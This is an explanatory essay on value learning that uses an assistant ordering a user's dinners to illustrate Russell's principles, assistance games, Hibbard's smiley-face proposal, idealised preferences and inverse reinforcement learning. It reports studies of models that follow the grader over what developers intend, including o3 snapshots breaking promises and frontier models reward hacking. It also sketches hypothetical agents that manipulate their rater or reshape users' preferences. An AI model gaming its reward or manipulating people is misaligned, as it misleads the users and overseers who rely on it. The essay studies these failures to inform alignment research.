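# Telling an AI to do what humans like: inferring preferences, following them as they change, and knowing when to stop

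## Why a goal would be left for the AI to work out

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that work out what to pursue from evidence about people, instead of starting with a goal that their designers have fully specified. Such a system is an agent, which in computer science means anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a thermostat or a household robot. Most agents start with an exact goal, as a chess program does with the rule for checkmate. A value-learning agent starts with something closer to "do what humans like" and has to work out the rest.

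Suppose Alice has a software assistant that orders her dinner every evening. She has told it to get her what she likes but hasn't given it a list. Her tastes will change over the following year.

### What a written goal leaves out

The usual alternative is to write the goal down, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI. People fix an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This works for chess, but Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly outside such artificial settings, and that a capable machine will pursue an incomplete objective just as hard as a complete one.

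Adding exceptions one at a time does not close the gap between the stated goal and what people want. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then having a more intelligent system bring about as many of them as possible. The easiest way to get a high count is to mass-produce little puppets that set off the recogniser. If the designers then require real humans, the best plan is to drug people. If they forbid drugs, the next plan is to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. After each fix, the machine still maximises the same count, using the easiest method that remains. Hibbard later accepted the objection. Russell makes a similar point in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*,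 where he says that designers can rule out the mistakes they think of, but a machine more intelligent than they are will have options they did not consider.

The harm from leaving something out of an AI's goal depends on what that thing competes with. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which everything a person values draws on the same limited resources, but the agent's written goal includes only some of it. The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. An even split gives each of them 5, for a total of 20. If the written goal includes only revenue and engagement,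 which are easier to measure, the agent raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero, assuming they cannot fall lower. The agent's score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value to the designers falls from 20 to 14.1.

If something the goal doesn't mention is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it, spend the freed resources on something the goal does mention, and score higher. So the agent keeps going until everything the goal leaves out is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell grant that this outcome need not be bad, but it becomes arbitrarily bad when the minimum is low enough and gains in one thing cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. They also found that, at least in theory, the person does better if she can revise the written goal periodically as results come in.

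In value learning, the agent does that revision itself. Soares compares it to recognising cats in video, where nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats, but programmers can build a system that learns to do so from examples.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

The field uses terms from decision theory to describe what the agent has to learn. A preference is a ranking, so Alice prefers stew to curry if she ranks stew above curry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. This distinguishes them from what a person chooses, says or enjoys, any of which may differ from her ranking. Which of these "like" should mean is a separate question.

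A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person ranks higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such numbers exist for any finite set of options as long as the person can compare every pair and her rankings never run in a circle. Real people sometimes violate both conditions. A reward function scores each step, such as one dinner, while a utility function scores a whole outcome, such as a year of dinners.

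A ranking does not show how far apart two options are. The usual way to measure the distance, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, uses lotteries. Suppose Alice ranks lamb stew first, mushroom pasta second and lentil curry last, and we score stew at 10 and curry at 0. We then offer her a choice between pasta for certain and a lottery that yields either stew or curry, and adjust the odds until she has no preference between the pasta and the lottery. If that happens at an 80% chance of stew, pasta scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

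The assistant does not know that this is Alice's ranking. It thinks she may instead put curry at 10 and stew at 0, with pasta still at 8. From the little it has seen, it gives the first ranking a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Probability here means the assistant's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, given its present evidence, and it changes as new evidence comes in. The expected utility of a dish is the sum of its utilities under the two rankings, each weighted by the probability of that ranking.

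| Dish | Utility if Alice prefers stew (0.7) | Utility if Alice prefers curry (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb stew | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Lentil curry | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Mushroom pasta | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Pasta is not Alice's favourite under either ranking, but an agent that maximises expected utility orders it because it is the dish expected to disappoint her least.

By giving both possible Alices a top score of 10, the last column assumes that they care equally about dinner. The curry-loving Alice might care far more, and no lottery that Alice accepts or refuses can settle this. Lotteries fix the distances within one ranking, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory warns that two people's scales therefore can't be compared, since one traveller may be thrilled by a trip that another considers only the least bad option. The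 problem gets worse when an earlier and a later Alice have to be weighed against each other.

### Russell's three principles

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed replacing the standard model with three principles for the designers of such machines. The agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which here includes any choice a person makes.

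Under the first principle, the agent has no interests of its own. Russell contrasts this agent with an employee, whom an employer has to pay or otherwise induce to do what the employer wants.

Most of the novelty is in the second. Russell argues that an assistant unsure between two rankings can average them into a fixed goal only if no further evidence can arrive. Alice's dinner shows why. If the assistant takes the last column of the table as its fixed goal (stew 7, curry 3, pasta 8), it orders pasta, as before. Now suppose it can ask Alice first, she answers truthfully, and asking loses no utility. The uncertain assistant expects to hear "stew" with probability 0.7 and "curry" with probability 0.3, and to order a dish worth 10 either way, so asking raises its expected utility from 8 to 10. The assistant with the averaged goal gains nothing by asking, because no answer can change its numbers,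 and it keeps ordering pasta even when Alice says she wants stew.

So the agent has to remain uncertain, and Russell's third principle supplies the evidence that reduces its uncertainty as it works. Its starting beliefs matter too, because an agent that gives a preference a probability of exactly zero can never learn that a person has it, whatever the evidence. Russell therefore wants the agent to start with some probability, however small, on every possible preference.

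Russell and his colleagues formalized the idea as the assistance game, which they first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent and the person share the same payoff, the person's utility, but in the basic version only the person knows what it is. The agent watches the person, updates its beliefs about that utility, and acts. The person knows the agent is watching and may act in ways that teach it. Under certain conditions, the agent also has a reason to let the person switch it off.

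### Understanding what people want and pursuing it

The second and third principles do not make an agent care about what it learns. The first principle has to do that, and it must be engineered separately. Soares compares this to evolution. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable so that they would reproduce, but they have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. An agent could likewise understand its designers' intentions without wanting to fulfill them.

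When Soares wrote, both halves looked hard. Language models have since made the first much easier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. Because it could do so openly, in answer to a question, he argued that designers had something close to a usable statement of human values. He did not claim that the model cared about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, replied that this had never been the hard part, because getting a pattern into a system's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. Another commenter asked how anyone knows that a model which reliably does as people ask is only predicting what they want. That is a fair challenge, and answering it requires a test in which a model that only predicts what people want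 would behave differently from one that pursues it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model does when it believes that its grader rewards one thing and its developers prefer another. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 during this training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. For a late snapshot, the copy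 taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy taught that it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. Both copies therefore mostly did what the grader rewarded rather than what the leadership preferred. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. None of the snapshots had gone through safety training, so these figures do not describe a finished product. They still show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue something other than what it believes its developers want.

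Behaviour outside such experiments supports the same conclusion. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts older systems, which exploited flaws in their scoring without understanding what their designers intended, with newer ones, which can describe the intention and often cheat anyway. Models still misunderstand tasks, though. In the tests of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models scored well on the stated reward but poorly on hidden safety objectives, and some conduct that looked safe came from misreading the task.

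Most formal work on value learning doesn't address this problem. An assistance game defines the agent's payoff as the person's utility, and so assumes that the first principle holds. Its results are about agents that do pursue what the person wants, and even these agents can go wrong in many ways.

### A target that moves

In the basic assistance game, the assistant's beliefs change but Alice's utility function doesn't. The assistant starts with a 0.7 probability that she prefers stew, sees her choose, and ends up nearly certain. Every observation is evidence about the same fixed preferences, so more observations can only help on average, and a dinner from last January counts as much as one from last week.

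Suppose instead that Alice picks sixty dinners herself from a menu of stew and curry, and her tastes change halfway through. She chooses stew 27 times in the first thirty dinners and 3 times in the last thirty. An assistant that assumes her tastes are fixed pools all sixty dinners, finds 30 stews and concludes that she is indifferent, which she never was. It had enough data, but it treated evidence about two different rankings as evidence about one. When tastes change, old choices may no longer reflect what a person wants, and a longer record can make the estimate worse.

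A third case falls between these two. Alice may give up stew because her doctor has told her that it is bad for her heart. Her ranking of dishes has changed, but she still cares about the same basic things, good food and a long life. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes changes like this, which come from a change in a person's beliefs, from changes in her basic evaluations. The difference matters to the assistant because Alice's ranking should change back if the doctor turns out to be wrong, but there would be no reason to expect that if her basic evaluations had changed.

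Some economists have doubted that the second kind is needed. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that habits, addictions and fashions are all compatible with stable underlying preferences, once one allows for changes in prices, incomes and information. If they were right, the preferences the assistant had to infer would be hard to discover but would never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to think they claimed too much. Appetites shift with blood sugar, hormones and age, and most people remember their own tastes changing. Shakespeare's Benedick observes that a man "loves the meat in his youth that he cannot endure in his age", and new information about meat is an unlikely explanation for that change. Russell lists changes in human preferences among the open problems for his own approach.

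Over Alice's year, the assistant has several jobs. It needs a definition of "what Alice likes". It has to infer her likes from what she does, including her mistakes, and track them as they change. If she asked for a strict diet in January and wants none of it in June, the assistant needs a rule for which preference to follow. The dinners it orders also influence her. A month of lentils may teach her to like lentils, and an agent scored by her satisfaction could gain by steering her towards whatever is easiest to supply. On any given evening, the assistant can also defer to Alice by proposing a dinner and letting her accept it or switch the assistant off. By December she may have taken up cooking and want no dinners ordered. The assistant then has to stop, either by waiting for her to switch it off or by switching itself off.

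## What "what humans like" could refer to

The word "like" in the instruction "do what humans like" can mean several things. Even the technical word "preference" has three senses, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*: a disposition to choose one option over another, a feeling of liking it more, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. An agent could also go by what people say they approve of, or by outward signs such as smiles and star ratings.

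Suppose Alice's assistant spends a month collecting every kind of evidence about the same three dishes. Her doctor has test results that count against both the stew and the creamy pasta, but Alice hasn't seen them yet.

| What "like" means | What the assistant measures | Lamb stew | Lentil curry | Mushroom pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | Times she picked it in 20 dinners | 12 | 3 | 5 |
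| What she says she approves of | Her answer, out of 10, when asked if she should eat it more often | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| How satisfied she feels | Her mood, out of 10, an hour after eating | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| What she would want if informed and reflective | An estimate, out of 10, of her view once she had seen the results and thought about them | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Outward signs of liking | Smiles per dinner on the kitchen camera | 9 | 4 | 6 |

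Stew ranks highest on choices and smiles, curry on approval and informed preference, and pasta on satisfaction. More data of the same kinds would make each row more precise but wouldn't establish which row the assistant should follow. A capable assistant can also do more than choose a dish, so it may find ways to raise any of these numbers that have little to do with the food.

### Choices, statements and feelings

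Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, contrasts them with the ideal preferences a person would have if she were rational and informed. Choices are easy to record, and an assistant that follows revealed preferences orders stew. If it is scored on the share of its offers that Alice accepts, a capable assistant will also make them when she is most likely to accept. It might show her the menu at nine in the evening, when she is too hungry to refuse.

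A record of choices also leaves out the reasons for them. Spizzirri (2026) observes in *The Specification Trap* that the same choice could reflect a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to influence what the AI does later. Alice may pick stew so often only because no other dish arrives before her evening shift.

The assistant could ask her instead. But psychologists have known since the 1930s that what people say they prefer often differs from what they do, which Li discusses as the attitude-behaviour gap. Alice rates curry 9 out of 10 but picks it only three times in twenty. It isn't obvious which number to believe, because she may be telling the assistant what she thinks a sensible person would eat, or she may sincerely want help resisting the stew. An assistant that maximises stated approval orders curry, but it also has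 an incentive to ask in ways that raise her ratings, for example just after she has read an article about heart disease. The same incentive can lead an agent to flatter the people who rate it.

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton favour measuring what happens after the agent has acted. In a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they suggest that users could report whether a cake was tasty to help an assistant provide better recipes. They argue that people who judge ideas in advance will mark down good ones they don't yet appreciate. For example, Alice would never ask for a dish she hasn't heard of, but after eating it she can tell whether she enjoyed it.

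But her enjoyment depends on more than the dish. An assistant that maximises her enjoyment could cancel her lunch so that she arrives at dinner hungry, or send her bad meals for a week so that an ordinary one seems delightful. She also cares about things other than enjoyment. If she gives up lamb because she objects to how farmers treat the animals, she knowingly accepts duller dinners, and an assistant that slips lamb stock into her curry to cheer her up has not done what she likes.

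### Hibbard's smiling faces

The best-known dispute about outward signs concerns a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to reward machines for happy faces and voices. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) sought an alternative to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines something like love for people. Engineers would build a trained recogniser of happiness into more intelligent machines as their permanent source of reward, and those machines would learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions.

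Eliezer Yudkowsky made the objection about drugs and puppets in a 2003 message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He added that the machine would appear to work only while it lacked the power to replace people with tiny mannequins. In a later book chapter, he asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) answered in the email *Re: Two draft papers* that "The AI *is* the code", so it does not review its code as a set of instructions and reject those that seem wrong. An outcome looks foolish to the programmers because they compare it with what they wanted. The machine has only the recogniser, which was trained when the machine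 was too weak to make molecular smiley faces, so nobody ever labelled one "not a smile".

Hibbard's premise has held up well, since today's models easily distinguish a cartoon from a face, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose the assistant's score comes from a program that counts smiles in the picture from Alice's kitchen camera, and the program counts a printed photograph of Alice smiling. The assistant may recognise that it is looking at a photograph, but this doesn't lower its score. Training the program better would help with the photograph and with other tricks, but only those the designers think of in time.

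Hibbard had already revised the design in 2004, so that the recogniser would keep learning and the people it currently recognised would confirm or correct its idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the revision made no relevant difference. Hibbard later gave up the proposal for another reason. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) says that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and that the argument about smiley faces was now moot. This error is worse than the one Yudkowsky had raised in 2006, because it remains even if the recogniser is perfect and every smile is real. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) therefore proposes that the machine judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time.

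Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *Happiness maximizer* sketches how such conversations tend to go. The proposal moves from smiley faces to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness", and finally "do what I mean", and at each step it becomes harder to say that the AI should "just" do it. Each version is closer to what people meant than the one before, but harder to measure.

### What people would want on reflection

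Suppose Alice asks an assistant to order the curry, not knowing that the restaurant now cooks it in peanut oil, to which she is allergic. She has chosen the curry, said she approves of it, and would smile when it arrived, but hardly anyone would think the assistant should order it. An assistant that serves her informed preferences would not order it, because it goes by what she would want if she knew what was in the food.

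In 2004, Yudkowsky extended this idea to humanity as a whole and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would extrapolate from people's current wishes to what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where the resulting wishes cohere, or agree, and hold back where they conflict. Applied to one person, an assistant might predict ten ways in which Alice could learn and reflect over the coming years. In all ten she refuses curry cooked in peanut oil, but she becomes a vegetarian in only six. The assistant would therefore cancel the curry and let her decide about the lamb.

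If the assistant dropped the requirement of agreement and maximised its best guess at Alice's idealised preferences, it would stop ordering lamb tonight, over her objections, to suit a future vegetarian Alice who may never exist. An idealised preference can therefore differ from what was meant by "what humans like".

The main objection is that nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is far from clear how a machine could be made to follow so abstract a principle. The result may depend on which facts Alice learns first, whom she talks to and how long she reflects, and somebody has to choose all this for her. Asking which method she would choose on reflection doesn't help, because answering that already requires a method of reflection. Spizzirri similarly argues that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are themselves values and can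 conflict, so the regress either stops at an arbitrary point or never stops. Idealising also carries a risk, since real deliberation may go well partly because people cannot alter their own minds however they like. Someone with that power might begin by making herself permanently certain of her religion, and all her later reflection would start from that certainty.

A defender can reply that the process can start from Alice's present standards of good reasoning and let her revise them. Many cases, like the peanut oil, get the same answer under any reasonable method, and in the others the requirement of agreement keeps the agent from acting. I think this reply successfully defends idealised preference as a way of correcting mistakes. It helps much less with questions on which thoughtful people still disagree widely after reflection, because the agent would have little to guide it.

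### Approval of actions instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an approval-directed agent, which needs to idealise much less. It estimates how highly the person would rate each available action if she thought about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, without pursuing any outcome of its own.

In the earlier example of the assistant that cancels lunch to improve dinner, Alice's enjoyment might be 8 if it simply ordered pasta and 10 if it cancelled her lunch first. An agent that maximises her enjoyment would cancel lunch. But if someone described both actions to Alice, she might rate simply ordering pasta 7 and cancelling lunch first 1. An approval-directed agent would then just order the pasta, because her rating reflects her objections to the method as well as her feelings about the result.

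The drawback, which Silver and Sutton point to, is that the agent will not take good actions that Alice fails to appreciate in advance. She can reduce this problem by approving of experiments, such as an unfamiliar dish every Friday.

A more serious objection is that the agent could get high ratings by working on the rater. Suppose it could send Alice a month of slanted messages that would leave her delighted with anything it did, including the messages. There are then four ratings to consider:

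| Action | Rating by Alice as she is | Rating by Alice after the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Order dinner | 7 | 5 |
| Send the messages | 0 | 10 |

Suppose an agent rates each action by asking the Alice who would exist afterward. It compares 7 for ordering dinner with 10 for sending the messages, and sends the messages. Christiano replies that an approval-directed agent should instead estimate the probability *p* that the Alice doing the rating is the altered one, and use the same *p* for both actions. Ordering dinner then scores 7(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, or 7 − 2*p*, and sending the messages scores 10*p*. Dinner scores higher whenever *p* is below 7/12, or about 0.58.

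So the agent no longer gains from the change its own action would make in the rater. But the reply is incomplete, because an agent that already expects an altered Alice will send the messages and make its expectation come true. Designers could avoid this by fixing *p* at zero, which means always asking what the unaltered Alice would say. They would still have to specify what it means for her to consider an action "at length". This is the problem of idealisation again, applied to one action at a time instead of humanity's whole future.

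### The case against preferences as the target

All these proposals assume that the right target is some kind of preference or attitude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this broader outlook "preferentist" and reject it, partly because a preference ranking leaves out a person's reasons for it. If Alice ranks curry above lamb stew to spare animals, she will refuse a cheap chicken pie, but if she does so because lamb is expensive, she will welcome the pie. An assistant that has learned only her ranking cannot predict whether she will want it.

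They also argue that people's rankings have gaps. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a hundred dollars to one would settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent such a gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. These gaps may be common. Li cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

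Satisfying some preferences may not be good for the people who hold them. People adapt their wishes to what is available to them, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued, and some wishes come from addiction or oppression.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who learns what the user prefers without presuming to be certain of it, leaves hard choices to the user, and refuses to harm others on the user's behalf. They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. The people comparing answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless,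 rather than whether they personally like it.

Spizzirri's criticism is broader and applies to any method that optimises towards a formal statement of values, including assistance games. Spizzirri makes three arguments. First, facts about what people choose do not entail what anyone ought to do. Second, human values such as liberty and equality have no common measure (a view taken from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin), so no single ranking can be complete. Third, a powerful AI changes the world in ways that change what the values mean. For example, designers might train an assistant to get users' explicit approval as a form of consent before it acts. Users might later trust it so much that they approve of things they would otherwise have refused, and their consent would no longer protect them even though they still gave explicit approval.

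A defender of preferences can answer much of this. The first argument shows that designers need a moral premise, such as "people should generally get what they would want", but they can state it openly and use data to apply it. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the problem. Yet every approach needs such a premise, including Spizzirri's suggestion that AI systems should develop values through interaction, because somebody has to say which developments count as good.

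The argument from conflicting values also applies to targets other than preferences. Hibbard noted in 2014 that incomplete or circular preferences do not determine a best outcome. An agent that has to act therefore needs another way to choose, whatever its target is. An assistant that follows the norms of its role will also meet cases where honesty and kindness conflict. Both this assistant and an agent that serves preferences can leave such cases to the person. Spizzirri objects that consulting people about every decision is impractical, but the agent would need to consult them only about the hard ones.

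The consent example is harder to answer, because asking Alice again doesn't help if the problem is how she came to answer as she does. Even here, Spizzirri claims only that there is a limit to what such methods can achieve, and allows that partial specifications, revised as people go along, may work in practice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people readily trade quality against cost, and a single reward function can represent what they want well enough. Ordering Alice's dinner is mostly such a task. Their criticisms apply more strongly as the assistant handles more of her life, but even then the good assistant they describe has to find out what she prefers.

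### Whose liking counts

"Humans" is plural, and people like different things. Suppose Alice now shares her dinners with Ben and Chloe, and the assistant can order only one dish for all three.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Stew | Pasta | Curry |
| Ben | Pasta | Curry | Stew |
| Chloe | Curry | Stew | Pasta |

Alice and Chloe prefer stew to pasta, so stew beats pasta by two votes to one. Alice and Ben prefer pasta to curry, so pasta beats curry, but Ben and Chloe prefer curry to stew, so curry beats stew. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Whichever dish the assistant orders, two of the three people would have preferred the same other dish.

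Voting in rounds produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the rounds. If the assistant puts stew against pasta first, stew wins and then loses to curry. If it puts pasta against curry first, pasta wins and then loses to stew. The dish left out of the first round always wins, so the assistant can choose the winner by setting the order, even when everyone votes honestly.

Scoring the dishes doesn't produce a winner either. The Borda count gives a dish two points for each first place and one for each second place, and all three dishes tie at 3 points. This matters for AI because, according to research that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, reinforcement learning from human feedback amounts to a Borda count when the comparisons come from many people.

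The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up utilities instead. He proved in 1955 that if every individual and the group's decision-maker maximise expected utility, and the decision-maker prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the decision-maker's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals'. Suppose each person's first choice scores 10 and their last scores 0, while the second choice scores 8 for Alice, 5 for Ben and 2 for Chloe. With equal weights, stew totals 12, curry 15 and pasta 18, so the assistant orders pasta. If Chloe's utilities count double, curry wins with 25. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi favoured equal ones because he thought an impartial judge should imagine having the same chance of being anyone, but this requires a common scale of utility, which lotteries cannot provide either between people or between one person's earlier and later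 preferences.

Hibbard's original proposal recognised another danger of averages, that a machine maximising average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. A dinner service could similarly raise its average rating by driving away unhappy customers. If three customers rate it 9, 9 and 3, losing the third customer raises the average from 7 to 9.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any fixed sum of preferences is the right aim, and suggest that some objections should work as vetoes. If Ben were allergic to lentils, two votes for curry should not outweigh his one. Someone still has to decide which objections are serious enough to count as vetoes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate this. Much of the formal work on value learning avoids the issue by assuming that the agent serves only one person.

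## How the agent infers preferences, and what behaviour cannot settle

Even an agent designed to serve one person's preferences can't observe them. It sees what Alice orders and has to infer the ranking behind her orders. To do this, it needs a set of hypotheses about her utility function, a model of how someone with a given utility function makes choices, a rule for updating its beliefs, and a rule for acting on them.

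### From choices to beliefs

Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses. Either Alice prefers vegetarian dinners to meat by 1 unit of utility, or she prefers meat by 1 unit. It has no evidence yet, so it gives each a probability of 0.5.

The assistant could assume that Alice always picks what she prefers. One vegetarian order would then settle the question, and a meat order the next evening would contradict everything it believed. Since people do slip, most work in the field assumes noisily rational choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If *U*(*c*) is the utility of option *c*, the formula is:

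probability of choosing *c* = exp(beta × *U*(*c*)) ÷ the sum of exp(beta × *U*(*o*)) over all available options *o*

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and beta is the person's reliability. At a beta of 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high beta they almost always pick the best option. With a beta of 1 and a gap of 1 unit, Alice picks the kind of dinner she prefers with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or 0.73, and the other kind with probability 0.27.

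Now Alice orders a vegetarian dinner. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that order if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. The belief that she prefers vegetarian dinners rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If she orders vegetarian three times in a row, the probability of those orders is 0.73³, or 0.39, if she prefers vegetarian and 0.27³, or 0.02, if she prefers meat. The belief rises to 0.39/(0.39 + 0.02), or about 0.95.

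| Vegetarian orders in a row | Belief that she prefers vegetarian (beta 0.5) | Belief (beta 1) | Belief (beta 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

One order from a person with a beta of 3 is as strong evidence as three from a person with a beta of 1. Finally, the assistant chooses the dinner with the higher expected utility. Suppose a dinner of the kind Alice prefers is worth 1 and the other kind 0. After three vegetarian orders at a beta of 1, a vegetarian dinner has an expected utility of 0.95 and a meat dinner 0.05, so the assistant orders vegetarian. If Alice overrules it and asks for meat, its belief that she prefers vegetarian food falls back to 0.88.

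The formula depends only on beta multiplied by the gap in utility, so someone with a beta of 2 and a gap of 1 orders like someone with a beta of 1 and a gap of 2. We therefore can't tell from Alice's orders alone whether she cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

Economists use the same formula to estimate what consumers want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace its use in economics to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s and explain that economists usually interpret the randomness differently. In economists' models, the person makes no mistakes. Alice orders meat tonight because she had lentils for lunch, which the observer doesn't know. The probabilities are the same under both interpretations, but they call for different behaviour from an assistant. A helpful assistant might ask Alice whether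 she meant to order meat if the choice was a slip, but should just order it if she had a reason.

People make many choices for the sake of something later, and inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, extends the method to such choices. The agent watches a sequence of actions and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In the formula, the utility of an option becomes the reward of an action plus the rewards that the person can expect afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In 2008, researchers applied such a method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where 110 million trips were used to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers trade off traffic,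 distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Other behaviour as evidence

Orders aren't the only evidence of what people prefer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers many kinds of human behaviour if the agent treats each as a choice from a set of options. When a person pushes a robot's arm aside, she has chosen that push over the others she could have given. When she switches the robot off, she has chosen for it to do nothing from then on instead of what it was about to do. Even the state of a room is evidence. A robot that finds shoes in a row by the front door can infer that somebody cared enough to line them up.

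For each kind of behaviour, the agent needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option means for the agent's own actions. The instruction "Don't go over the rug" has no utility in itself, so the agent has to translate it into the set of routes that avoid the rug and score those routes.

Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent that has to guess which options a person had may guess wrong. Suppose the restaurant had run out of meat on all three evenings when Alice ordered vegetarian. Her orders are then no evidence of what she prefers, and the correct belief is still 0.5, but an assistant that doesn't know about the shortage will arrive at 0.95. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that mistakes of this kind can be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

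### Asking and teaching in an assistance game

So far Alice has ordered dinner as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she knows the assistant is learning from her, and both want the result to be good for her. Both can therefore act in new ways.

The assistant can also ask Alice. After one vegetarian order, the best dinner it can choose has an expected utility of 0.73. A truthful answer would let it order a dinner with a utility of 1, a gain of 0.27. If the interruption lowers Alice's utility by 0.1, the assistant should ask. After three vegetarian orders, the gain is only 0.05, so it should order without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds this kind of decision into assistants based on language models. Its method describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language and uses a language model to simulate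 a user with each one.

Alice can also use her choices to teach the assistant what she likes. Suppose the assistant will watch what she orders tonight and then choose her next ten dinners. She usually enjoys a vegetarian dinner 1 unit more than a meat one, but tonight's only vegetarian dish is a limp salad that she would enjoy 1 unit less than the burger. The assistant doesn't know the salad is bad. If she orders the burger, she may get ten meat dinners and lose 10 units. If she orders the salad, she loses 1 unit tonight and gets the dinners she wants.

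The assistant has to interpret Alice's order correctly for this to work. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what a robot learns from one action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done under any other preference. The salad is good evidence if a meat-loving Alice would have ordered the burger, but it is no evidence if she would have ordered the salad either way because it arrives fastest.

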